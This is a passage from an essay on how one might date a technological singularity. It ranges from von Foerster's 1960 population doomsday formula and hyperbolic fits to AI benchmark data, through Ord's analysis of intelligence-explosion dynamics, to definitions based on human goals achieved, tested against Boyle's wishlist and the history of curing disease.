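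The estimated date also depends on which years we use. A straight line through the reciprocals of the 1960 and 1972 populations reaches zero in about 2017. The same method gives about 2092 from the figures for 2000 and 2020, and about 2139 from those for 2020 and 2024. Any two years between which the population grew will give a date, so getting one is not evidence that the curve is a hyperbola. The data don't fix the model's constants precisely either. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, suggests that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye.

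The exact Friday was never a serious prediction. The paper gives an error of five and a half years either way, a range of 2021 to 2032, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the thirteenth was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. But the forecast is wrong even at the late end of that range. If we move t₀ to 2032 and leave the other constants alone, the formula still gives about 31 billion people for the middle of 2026.

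### Why two thousand years of data did not help

Von Foerster and his colleagues had some grounds for confidence. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noted that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, but that figure measures calendar time. Growing from a single person to the population they last observed takes fewer than 32 doublings, and they were extrapolating from there to infinitely many.

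The record also came from centuries in which the world's birth rate had never fallen far. The paper correctly predicted that food would not limit population growth. Cohen attributes the slowdown to people choosing to have fewer children, and the 24 estimates could not have shown how strong that effect would be. N-IUSSP's *World population, 1950-2100* (2025) reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline.

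An exponential curve would have predicted population better than the hyperbola, which was wrong by a factor of 58 in 2026. If a forecaster in 1960 had started from the real population and held growth at the formula's rate for that year, 1.5 per cent, the forecast would have been 7.4 billion for 2020 and 8.1 billion for 2026, both within about 7 per cent of the actual figures. This accuracy was partly luck, because real growth rose to about 2 per cent before falling below 1 per cent.

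It is unclear how seriously the authors took their own date. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. *Science* marked the approaching date with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, and Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha says Birchenall covers the paper's innovation, early successes and final failure, but misses that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He says von Foerster expected something to keep the population in bounds, and wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt.

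The 1960 paper partly supports this. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, which would mean halving the birth rate, with families of just over two children. But the authors thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish and urged people to act instead of waiting for nature, so they were not predicting that all would be well. People have since done much of what the authors asked, mostly without a central mechanism. Shendruk puts today's birth rate at roughly half that of 1960, and *World Population (2024 and historical)* gives 2.25 children per woman in 2024.

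MacEachern is less sure what von Foerster intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He once wrote a withering answer to a critical letter, learned just before publication that the letter was a joke, and had to revise it.

If Rocha is right, the paper's date was a deadline by which population growth had to change in some way. This claim is weaker than a forecast of what would happen on that date, and it has come true. A hyperbola fitted to progress in AI could likewise mean only that something about that progress must change by a certain date.

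### Two attempts to find a date in AI data

The software writer Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and published a countdown, accurate to the millisecond, to a Tuesday in 2034. The measures were:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys
- the interval between major model releases
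- the number of papers in the past year about "emergent" behaviour in AI
- the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes.

Pedersen first looked for the single date that best fitted all five measures, but the best date was always the latest one the search allowed. This happened because a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a very distant date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen then searched each measure separately for a date that fitted better than any earlier or later one. Only the count of "emergent" papers had such a date. Without that count, the date returned to the latest one allowed. Three of the exam scores later turned out to be wrong, but correcting them did not move the date.

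Pedersen admits that the project is "unhinged" but seriously concludes from it that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about machines does not follow, because Pedersen had converted tokens per dollar to logarithms, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Exam scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they could not have shown a hyperbola however fast the models improved.

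The test also has a flaw that affects the one successful measure, the paper count. Pedersen rejected exponentials at the start because they never reach infinity, and so compared hyperbolas only with each other and with straight lines. But an exponential also bends upwards, and the hyperbola that best matches its bend reaches infinity at a finite date. For a quantity that doubles exactly every two years, a hyperbola fitted to six years of data would reach infinity about six years after the middle of the record. Anyone repeating the fit later would get a later date, much as the "knee" of an exponential moves with the end of the chart. The paper count may be hyperbolic, but Pedersen's test cannot distinguish hyperbolic growth from exponential growth.

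A more promising measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In 2025, soon after METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5, a contributor to an online forum fitted these horizons with

H = C / (t* − t)^q

The hyperbolas seemed to fit much better than an exponential. They reached infinity in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. All three dates have passed, and no AI system has an infinite time horizon.

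The author had published the code, and a reply found the error there. The author had fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting logarithms keeps the percentage errors small, which allows large absolute errors on the longest and most recent horizons, and the author then scored both curves by absolute error. The critic tried both methods on both curves and got these total squared errors:

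| Curve | Fit to raw horizons | Fit to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 0.21 | 6.9 |
| Exponential | 0.11 | 1.29 |

The original post compared 0.21 with 1.29. When both curves are treated the same way, the exponential has about half the hyperbola's error on the raw horizons and about a fifth of its error on their logarithms. The post's author checked this, agreed and corrected the post.

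The post also contained an earlier warning, because its fitting errors kept falling as q rose to 40, and a hyperbola with a high q is almost an exponential. If we set t* = q/b, the curve is proportional to 1/(1 − bt/q)^q, which approaches e^(bt) as q grows. The post's dates for infinity moved later as q rose, as t* = q/b implies, by about half a year for each unit of q. At that rate, q = 40 would put infinity around 2047. The author had ruled out high values of q partly because similar exponents in physics are small, so the 2026 date depended more on that assumption than on the data.

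The critic advised against extending any of these curves far. A double exponential was nearly identical to the exponential over the existing data but predicted much faster growth later. An S-curve, which had more constants to adjust, fitted slightly better and predicted much slower growth.

Expecting a slowdown can be just as risky. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Wharton team that fitted curves to METR's data early in 2026 and expected progress to flatten. The next model beat their forecast. The post recommends studying the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they work out how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. This is good advice, but von Foerster also had a theory of the process, and it was wrong about births, though right about food.

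### Which feedback loops reach infinity

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, studies the process itself. He asks what would have to be true of AI systems that help to build better AI systems for their capability to reach infinity on a date. Let A be some measure of capability, and suppose its rate of increase depends on its current level:

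dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity at that time if the integral is finite, and never does if the integral grows without limit. The table gives four cases, using natural logarithms.

| f(A) | Time to reach infinity | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| A | No finite time | Exponential |
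| A log A | No finite time | Double exponential |
| A (log A)² | 1/log A₀ | Faster than any hyperbola |
| A² | 1/A₀ | Hyperbolic |

Economists usually assume that A grows at the rate f(A) = kA^r. Growth is exponential if r = 1, while for any higher r it is faster than exponential and A reaches infinity on a finite date. Because faster-than-exponential growth and a finite date always occur together under this assumption, people easily treat them as the same thing.

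A quantity can grow faster than exponentially and eventually pass any finite level without reaching infinity on any date. One example is a quantity A that grows at the rate A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. If A starts at about 2.72, where its logarithm is 1, it reaches 10¹⁰⁰ after 5.4 units of time and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ after 7.7. Kurzweil's double exponential for computing also stays finite at every date.

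Ord thinks such growth is possible. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other, then f(A) is proportional to A log A. He concedes that slight changes to this equation would give a different kind of growth.

The condition for a date can also come out of a standard economic model of research. In that model, twice as many researchers produce 2^λ times as much progress, where λ is at most 1 because they duplicate each other's work. Another number, β, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research and A is their computational efficiency, then a rise in A has the same effect as hiring more researchers. With the amount of hardware fixed, the equation becomes

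dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

So A reaches infinity if λ is greater than β. Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

### Why the loop has to get faster

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but building a new AI system takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its "generation time". For AI, it ranges from seconds for a program that rewrites the instructions around a model to decades for a new way of making chips.

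A cannot reach infinity on any date if every trip takes at least some minimum time, even if the trips get shorter. Only finitely many trips fit into a finite period, and each one adds a finite amount. For example, f(A) = A² gives a hyperbola in continuous time but only double exponential growth in steps of fixed length.

Ord proves that A reaches infinity on a date if and only if the durations of all the trips add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Faster trips matter more than bigger improvements. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total duration is infinite, so A does not reach infinity on any date, even if it multiplies by 2^A on every trip. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total duration is finite, and adding only 1/n to A on each trip is enough for it to reach infinity on a date.

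The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and computers reach infinite speed after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and all later ones take a month each. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, which is very fast but exponential, so it never becomes infinite.

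Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum, because training a model or manufacturing a chip cannot become instantaneous. He therefore expects any faster-than-exponential growth, if it happens, to be temporary. As AI takes over the research, the generation time would fall and the growth rate would rise. Once the generation time neared its minimum, growth would become exponential again, at a higher rate than before, and it would later level off as capability approached some limit.

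He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round of the improvement loop takes. Observers would learn more from these than from the doubling time of capability, which can shrink towards zero even when every round takes the same time, provided the improvements keep getting bigger.

### What a finite record can show

Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. These figures show faster than exponential growth, but they do not show that the measure will reach infinity on a particular date, as a hyperbola does. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure will be about 310 times its starting value after a year, and it will still be finite after any number of years. Ord gives the continuous version of this curve as e^(0.05t²), with t in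 months.

More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because the integral for t* runs to infinity and any record stops at the present. A system that follows dA/dt = A² from a starting level of 1 has capability 1/(1 − t), which reaches 1,000 at t = 0.999 and infinity at t = 1. Another system could have the same record up to 1,000, then grow exponentially at the rate it had reached and never reach infinity. Conversely, a system could grow exponentially until it reached 1,000, then follow dA/dt = A²/1,000 and reach infinity one unit of time later.

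Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity. An analyst who assumes a power law can estimate r and calculate a date, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Ord still counts it as limited evidence for an explosion if each doubling of capability more than doubles the rate of improvement. This evidence is weaker near the borderline, because tiny differences in the curve change the outcome and measurements of intelligence are rough.

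It is hard to get an objective date for the singularity from a hyperbola. The computing-growth definition requires someone to choose a threshold. A hyperbola removes that choice, but someone still has to choose which curve to use, and that choice can move the date by decades or leave no date at all.

### Infinities that do no harm

Even a genuine mathematical singularity might be unimportant. Suppose an AI system gets 10 per cent of a set of tasks wrong, and the error rate falls by one percentage point each month. The average number of tasks per error then rises as follows.

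| Month | Error rate | Tasks per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 8 | 2% | 50 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 0% | Infinite |

The right-hand column is exactly 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the tenth month. But the system only improved steadily until it stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Ord makes the same point using the time between failures, and borrows a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 formula for a black hole went to infinity at the event horizon. Physicists eventually established that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and disappeared in others, whereas no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre.

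METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures, so the forum post could have been right about the hyperbola and still have found little of importance. By Ord's reasoning, a system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's tests, at any length, with perfect reliability. It might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might do harder tasks with much less computation. Such a system would matter a great deal to people who do those tasks for a living, but it would not by itself transform human affairs beyond recognition. The forum post included a similar reservation.

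The choice of scale matters less for whether a curve reaches infinity than for whether it is exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential if we measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent. People can therefore disagree about whether chess programs are improving exponentially even if they agree on the result of every game. But if a quantity reaches infinity on a date, its logarithm does so on the same date. Changing the measure can remove the infinity only when one measure has a ceiling and the other does not, as with a success rate and a time between failures.

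### Good models with wrong endings

Hyperbolic models can still be useful. Ord points out that a hyperbola could be a good model of the early part of a process that later levels off, just as an exponential can. If capability rose by many powers of ten before levelling off, a hyperbola that predicted most of this rise would be a successful model, even if it worked for only a short time. Some factor the model neglects would then have to take over before the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity.

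The population formula's values for 1960 to 2000 were within about 14 per cent of the real population. A planner in 1960 could have used the formula to estimate how many people would need food in 1985, but its estimate for 2020 would have been badly wrong.

According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview, Ord thinks AI systems improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously. He also warns in his paper that slower kinds of growth could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

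## Defining it by human goals achieved

The achieved-goals definition places the singularity at the first time when technology has fulfilled at least a share θ of a weighted list of human goals, G, within a period T. It doesn't matter which machines produce these results. Kurzweil and others promise such results, but none of the writers discussed here defines the singularity by them.

### The definition in symbols

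Suppose the list has n goals. Goal i has a weight wᵢ for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. Let aᵢ(t) be 1 if technology has fulfilled the goal by time t, and 0 if it has not. The score at time t is

S(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t)

and the singularity is the earliest t for which

S(t) − S(t − T) ≥ θ

With ten equally weighted goals, θ = 60 per cent and T = 20 years, the singularity occurs as soon as technology has fulfilled six of the ten within the previous twenty years. Fulfilling six goals gradually over two centuries would not meet this definition.

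Someone has to choose G, the weights, θ and T, and each choice can change the answer. "Cure cancer" is a single goal, but an oncologist might write it as two hundred, one for each kind of cancer, and cancer would then outweigh the other goals on the list. Weights can correct this, but someone then has to decide how much a cure for leukaemia matters compared with a proof in number theory. The choice of T determines whether a run of successes counts as a turning point or as ordinary progress.

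An awkward consequence of the formula is that gradual progress can rule out a later singularity, because each goal counts only once. A society that achieves half its goals over several centuries and the other half in a single year has no singularity at θ = 60 per cent, because too few goals remained to reach the threshold. It could have one only if its members drew up a new list.

The cut-off for θ is vague in the way that "heap" is vague. Suppose everyone agrees that fulfilling 95 per cent of a list of a thousand equal goals within ten years would be a singularity, and that fulfilling 5 per cent would not. One goal is a tenth of a percentage point, and it is hard to believe that one more could turn an ordinary decade into a singularity, just as one more grain of sand does not turn a scatter of grains into a heap. But if one goal never makes the difference, we can remove goals one at a time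 from the 95 per cent and conclude, after 900 steps, that fulfilling 5 per cent would also be a singularity.

A committee could fix the threshold θ at 50 per cent, just as the law in many countries makes people adults at 18 although nobody matures overnight. That would make the definition exact, but someone who preferred 60 per cent would not be making a mistake. On another approach, which some philosophers take to vague words, the singularity has definitely come when it has come for every reasonable value of θ, and definitely not come when it has come for none. The years between are borderline. Historians have the same problem dating the Industrial Revolution. If most of the goals were achieved within a year or two, the borderline period would be short and the choice of θ would hardly matter.

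### Two readings of "achieved"

Under the capability reading, a goal counts as achieved once the means to achieve it exist, whereas under the realisation reading it counts only once people's lives have changed accordingly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, draws much the same distinction between developing a cure for a disease and eradicating the disease from the world.

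The capability reading gives earlier dates, which are usually easier to establish. But under this reading, a cure that stays in a laboratory freezer would count even though it makes nobody healthier, much as the warehouse of idle processors counted under the computing-power definition.

The realisation reading is closer to what people have meant by the singularity, but it makes the date depend on hospital budgets, corruption and public trust. Amodei lists persuading people to accept effective treatments they distrust as one problem, and is less confident that AI can spread its benefits than that it can invent them. The reading also needs another number, the share of people whose lives have to change, which is as vague as θ.

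### The price of light

The main argument for defining the singularity by goals achieved is that people want computing for what it does. Another is that people can check whether a goal has been achieved without a theory of intelligence. A doctor can see that a patient has recovered without knowing the brain's computing capacity, though deciding what counts as a cure takes more care.

Economists have faced a similar choice between measuring a device and measuring the service it provides. William Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994) measures the price of light itself instead of the price of the goods people buy to produce it. Nordhaus chose lighting because light is the same service in any period, whereas most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800.

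In the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Tim Harford describes how Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp. Nordhaus measured light in lumen-hours, which let him compare a fire, a lamp and a bulb on a single scale. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so it produces about 13 lumen-hours for every hour it burns.

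Human Progress, a website on long-run living standards, gives his estimates of the labour needed to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours, a little less than an hour of light from a modern bulb. It took 58 hours in the Stone Age, mostly spent gathering wood, then 5.4 hours in 1800 and 0.22 hours in 1900. By 1992 it took 0.00012 hours, less than half a second.

A conventional price index tracks the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs, and misses most of the gain when people switch from one to the next. By that method, light became three to five times as expensive between 1800 and 1992, although the price of a lumen-hour fell to less than a hundredth of what it had been. Nordhaus calculated that the conventional method overstated the growth in price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Measuring the light sources better would not have fixed this, because the error came from pricing them instead of the light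 they produced.

The price of light also shows that people can fully achieve a goal while the trend that made it possible continues. By Harford's figures, a 60-hour week of work in 1900 paid for ten days of continuous light from one bulb. By 1920 it paid for more than five months, and by the early 1990s for 52 years. A household that wants five hours of light every evening needs 76 days' worth of continuous light a year, so a week's work began to cover a year of evenings sometime between 1900 and 1920. Light kept getting cheaper for the rest of the century, but such a household had already achieved its goal.

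Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports a newer British series in which a million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. Many people still live without light after sunset, however, and parts of Africa are dark in satellite images. Humanity solved the problem of lighting its evenings about a century ago on the capability reading, but has not yet solved it on the realisation reading.

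The precedent has limits because health, knowledge and freedom from want cannot be measured in a physical unit the way light can. Even light was not quite a single good, since a wood fire also kept people warm and cooked their food.

The definition also departs from how people have used the word, which in Carnap's terms is a loss of similarity. Under it, Vinge's golden age without superhuman minds could easily count as a singularity, though he denied that it would be one.

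Defining the singularity by goals achieved is also in some tension with the prediction horizon. Transpolitica defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", while a list of goals describes part of the outcome in advance. The two are compatible, because someone could foresee the end of disease and almost nothing else about the world that followed, but a list of goals can only include what people can imagine wanting.

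### Lists from Bacon to Bostrom

People drew up lists of human goals long before anyone spoke of a technological singularity. In 1627, a year after the philosopher Francis Bacon died, his chaplain published Bacon's *New Atlantis*, which ends with a list of about thirty wonders of nature for human use. The list includes longer life, cures for diseases thought incurable, pain relief, new foods, new species and greater pleasures of the senses. It also includes instruments of war and poison, which not everyone would count as achievements. Bacon listed longer life, the return of youth and the slowing of old age separately, so if all items had equal weight, a single treatment for ageing would count three times.

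Robert Boyle, the chemist and founding Fellow of the Royal Society, wrote a list of 24 goals in the 1660s. He copied most of it from Bacon's list, according to Ferlier (2018), but added practical goals such as finding longitude at sea. The science magazine Nautilus notes that he promised fame even to people who achieved "approximations" of his goals. The formula could count such partial achievements by letting aᵢ take values between 0 and 1. Neither Bacon nor Boyle called the fulfilment of his list a singularity or set a date for it.

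Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" to mean the merger of people with machines. A critical book chapter on his ideas, which shares the title *Machines of Loving Grace* with Amodei's essay, collects his promises that after the singularity there will be no poverty, disease or want, and people will live as long as they like. He treats these as benefits of the singularity, not as its definition.

Kurzweil's timetable confirms that he does not define the singularity by such goals. In 2024 he told an audience that by 2029 medical progress would give a careful person back a full year of life expectancy for every year lived, and more after that. That would achieve a major human goal sixteen years before 2045, his date for the singularity. His predictions about ageing have a poor record so far. In 2009 he said that technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, and it did not.

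Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, offers courses on using fast-improving technologies to solve "global grand challenges". That aim comes close to the achieved-goals definition, but Transpolitica notes that Singularity University uses "singularity" to mean the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film.

The list that fits the formula best is Amodei's. In biology and medicine, Amodei expects:

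- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
- a fall of 95 per cent or more in both cases of cancer and deaths from it
- prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for most people who already have one
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease
- better treatment of most other illnesses
- control over weight, appearance and reproduction
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years.

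Amodei guesses that AI systems able to do nearly everything biologists do could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could make 100 years' worth in a single year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. TechSpot reported that he repeated the forecast about lifespan at Davos in 2025.

The lifespan item has the weakest support. Amodei argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75, so another doubling to 150 would continue the trend. But much of that gain came from preventing child deaths, which can't produce a second gain of that size. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still relies on the trend.

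Amodei therefore supplies both G and T, and he calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He reserves "the Singularity" for the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, which he rejects because of physical and practical limits. His list is the best available example of how a singularity defined by achieved goals might look, but it would be wrong to describe him as a believer in one.

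The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for a state in which humanity's capabilities give it close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. He does not call this a singularity, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he avoids the word because writers have used it in so many confused senses. His definition of technological maturity concerns only capability, so a technologically mature civilisation could leave its sick untreated. It includes no list of aims and no period T.

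His idea offers a less arbitrary threshold, since the limit of what is feasible does not depend on anyone's taste. But nobody could confirm that a civilisation was close to that limit without knowing what else was possible.

### Testing the definition on Boyle's list

The Royal Society (2010) has published a transcript of the 24 items on Boyle's list. On a generous reading, technology has fulfilled 14 of them. The dates below are rough, and all except the one for the prolongation of life follow the capability reading.

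| Boyle's item | What fulfilled it | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| A certain way of finding longitude | John Harrison's sea watch | 1760s |
| A perpetual light | Electric light | 1880 |
| The art of flying | The Wright brothers' aeroplane | 1903 |
| Parabolic and hyperbolic glasses | Telescopes with hyperbolic mirrors | 1927 |
| Transmutation of metals | Physicists turn mercury into gold | 1941 |
| Staying long under water and moving freely there | The aqualung | 1943 |
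| Drugs for pain, sleep and the imagination | A series from ether (1846) to LSD | 1943 |
| Cure of diseases by transplantation | A kidney transplant | 1954 |
| Prolongation of life | English life expectancy reaches twice its old level of about 35 | 1950s |
| Light and very hard armour | Ceramic body armour | 1960s |
| Marks of youth, such as new teeth | Titanium dental implants | 1965 |
| Varnishes perfumable by rubbing | Scratch-and-sniff coatings | 1965 |
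| Faster growth from seed | Quick-ripening rice | 1966 |
| Transmutation of species | Genetic engineering | 1973 |

The other ten are unfulfilled or doubtful. Glass is still not malleable, people still need to sleep, and nobody has trained a person to live like a fish or built a ship that cannot sink. No chemist has found the alkahest, a liquid supposed to dissolve everything. Boyle also wanted pendulums that would work at sea. That item remains unfulfilled, although Harrison's watch gave navigators the timekeeping they needed by using a spring and a balance wheel.

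Another reader would score Boyle's list differently. *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle*, a blog post, counts almost everything on it as done "in some fashion". The Royal Society's *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010), a press release, takes "transplantation" to mean organ transplants. In Boyle's day the word could also mean transferring a disease from a patient to an animal or plant, and if he meant that, the goal has not been achieved. The date for achieving flight moves from 1903 to 1783 if balloons count.

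The fulfilled items span more than two hundred years. If we ignore T and weight every item equally, the score reaches one half in about 1965, with the twelfth success, which may have been the dental implant or the scented varnish. A list without T will always produce a date once enough items are fulfilled, even if nothing important changed then.

Adding the period T makes the result depend on how long T is. For each length, the table shows the largest number of items that technology fulfilled in any period of that length.

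| T | Most items fulfilled | Share of the list | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 21% | 1965 to 1973 |
| 25 years | 9 | 38% | 1941 to 1966 |
| 70 years | 12 | 50% | 1903 to 1973 |

If θ = ⅓ and T = 25 years, the singularity happened in about 1965. That date is not ridiculous, since the preceding decades had also brought antibiotics and nuclear power, but nobody in the debate means this by the singularity. With θ = ½ and the same T, no singularity has happened by Boyle's list and none can, because the ten remaining items make up only 42 per cent of it.

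The list also leaves out much of what changed ordinary life. Boyle asked for perfumed varnish but not for telephones, sewers or computers. A score based on his wishes would have missed many of these changes, and a list written in 2026 may well have similar gaps.

### What recognising it would be like

At least on the realisation reading, achieved goals would be far more visible to the public than a threshold of computing power. Patients would know they had recovered, families would notice that nobody died of cancer any more, and people with no interest in computers could follow the argument about whether the list was complete.

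On the capability reading, the singularity might also happen decades before anyone could confirm it. Amodei remarks in a note that scientists might double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it. If a treatment arrived in 2035, a patient who was 80 then would not turn 150 until 2105. Falling death rates among treated patients would be an earlier sign, but they could not directly show that people would live that long.

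People can tell much sooner when some goals have been met. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which describes where a certain function equals zero. Those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

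The next day, volunteers certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Mathematicians could confirm in a day that a goal that had stood for 167 years had been achieved, without a theory of Claude's intelligence.

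They could also confirm it without understanding the proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that Alpöge published no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres points out that the checks do not explain why the argument works. If the goal was to know whether the hypothesis is true, it has been met, but mathematicians who also wanted to understand why are still waiting.

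OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems are both among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Someone who took those seven as G, with θ = ¼ and T = 1 year, could say that the singularity had arrived in November 2026.

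Medicine made no comparable progress that autumn, and people continued to die of cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Amodei's reasons for expecting a delay apply here, since animal experiments can take months and human trials often take years. If a list of goals included both mathematics and medicine, the mathematical goals would probably be achieved first, and people who gave them a large weight might announce the singularity many years before people who cared mainly about health.

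## What it would take to check that disease has been cured

Almost every list of human goals, from Bacon's to Amodei's, includes curing disease. Checking whether this has been achieved is harder than it sounds, because "cured" can describe a patient, a disease that has a working treatment, or a whole population that no longer falls ill. There are four stages between the first success and the last.

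- A treatment works in a trial. Researchers give it to some patients, compare them with others, and find that it helps.
- A regulator approves it, so that doctors may prescribe it.
- Patients can get it. Someone has to diagnose them, supply the medicine and pay for it.
- The disease no longer occurs.

The capability reading stops at the first or second stage, and the realisation reading waits for the third or fourth.

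Even the first stage requires a convention about what counts as a cure. Doctors consider hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, cured if they find no virus in the patient's blood twelve weeks after the last tablet. This works well because the virus rarely returns later. Most cancers have no such test, so doctors often report the share of patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. That share can rise without anyone living longer. A man who dies of a tumour at 70 is not a five-year survivor if doctors found it at 67, but he is if a new scan found it at 62.

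Small trials can also miss a relapse rate that would affect many people. If none of 100 patients relapses, the true relapse rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because a treatment with that rate would show no relapses in 100 patients about one time in twenty. Among 47 million patients, 3 per cent is 1.4 million people.

### Smallpox, tuberculosis and hepatitis C

| Stage | Smallpox | Tuberculosis | Hepatitis C |
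|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a trial | 1796 (vaccine) | 1948 (one drug), 1950s (combinations) | Early 2010s |
| Approved | Before modern regulators existed | 1952 (isoniazid, in the US) | 2013 (sofosbuvir, in the US) |
| Most patients can get it | 1967 to 1977 | Still incomplete | Not yet |
| No longer occurs | 1977, outside laboratories | Not yet | Not yet |

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and they did it without a cure. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild relative of smallpox, then exposed him to smallpox, and the boy did not catch it. The World Health Organization intensified its eradication campaign in 1967. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, was the last person to catch the disease naturally, in October 1977, 181 years after Jenner's experiment. A photographer in Birmingham died the next year of smallpox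 caught from a laboratory.

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, after teams had spent more than two years looking for further cases. The delay between the achievement and its confirmation was therefore short. The first drug for treating smallpox, tecovirimat, won American approval only in 2018. Its makers had to rely on infected animals for evidence that it worked, since there were no human patients left. If a disease counted as cured only when a treatment had been proven in patients, smallpox would still count as uncured today.

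Tuberculosis is the opposite case, because good treatments exist but the disease is not close to ending. In a British trial published in 1948, 4 of 55 patients who received the antibiotic streptomycin died within six months, against 14 of 52 who had only bed rest. After five years, 32 of the first group and 35 of the second had died, largely because the bacteria had become resistant to the drug. Anyone who announced a cure at six months would have been wrong. Doctors achieved lasting cures in the 1950s by combining several drugs, and treatment today has a success rate of 88 per cent (UN News, 2025).

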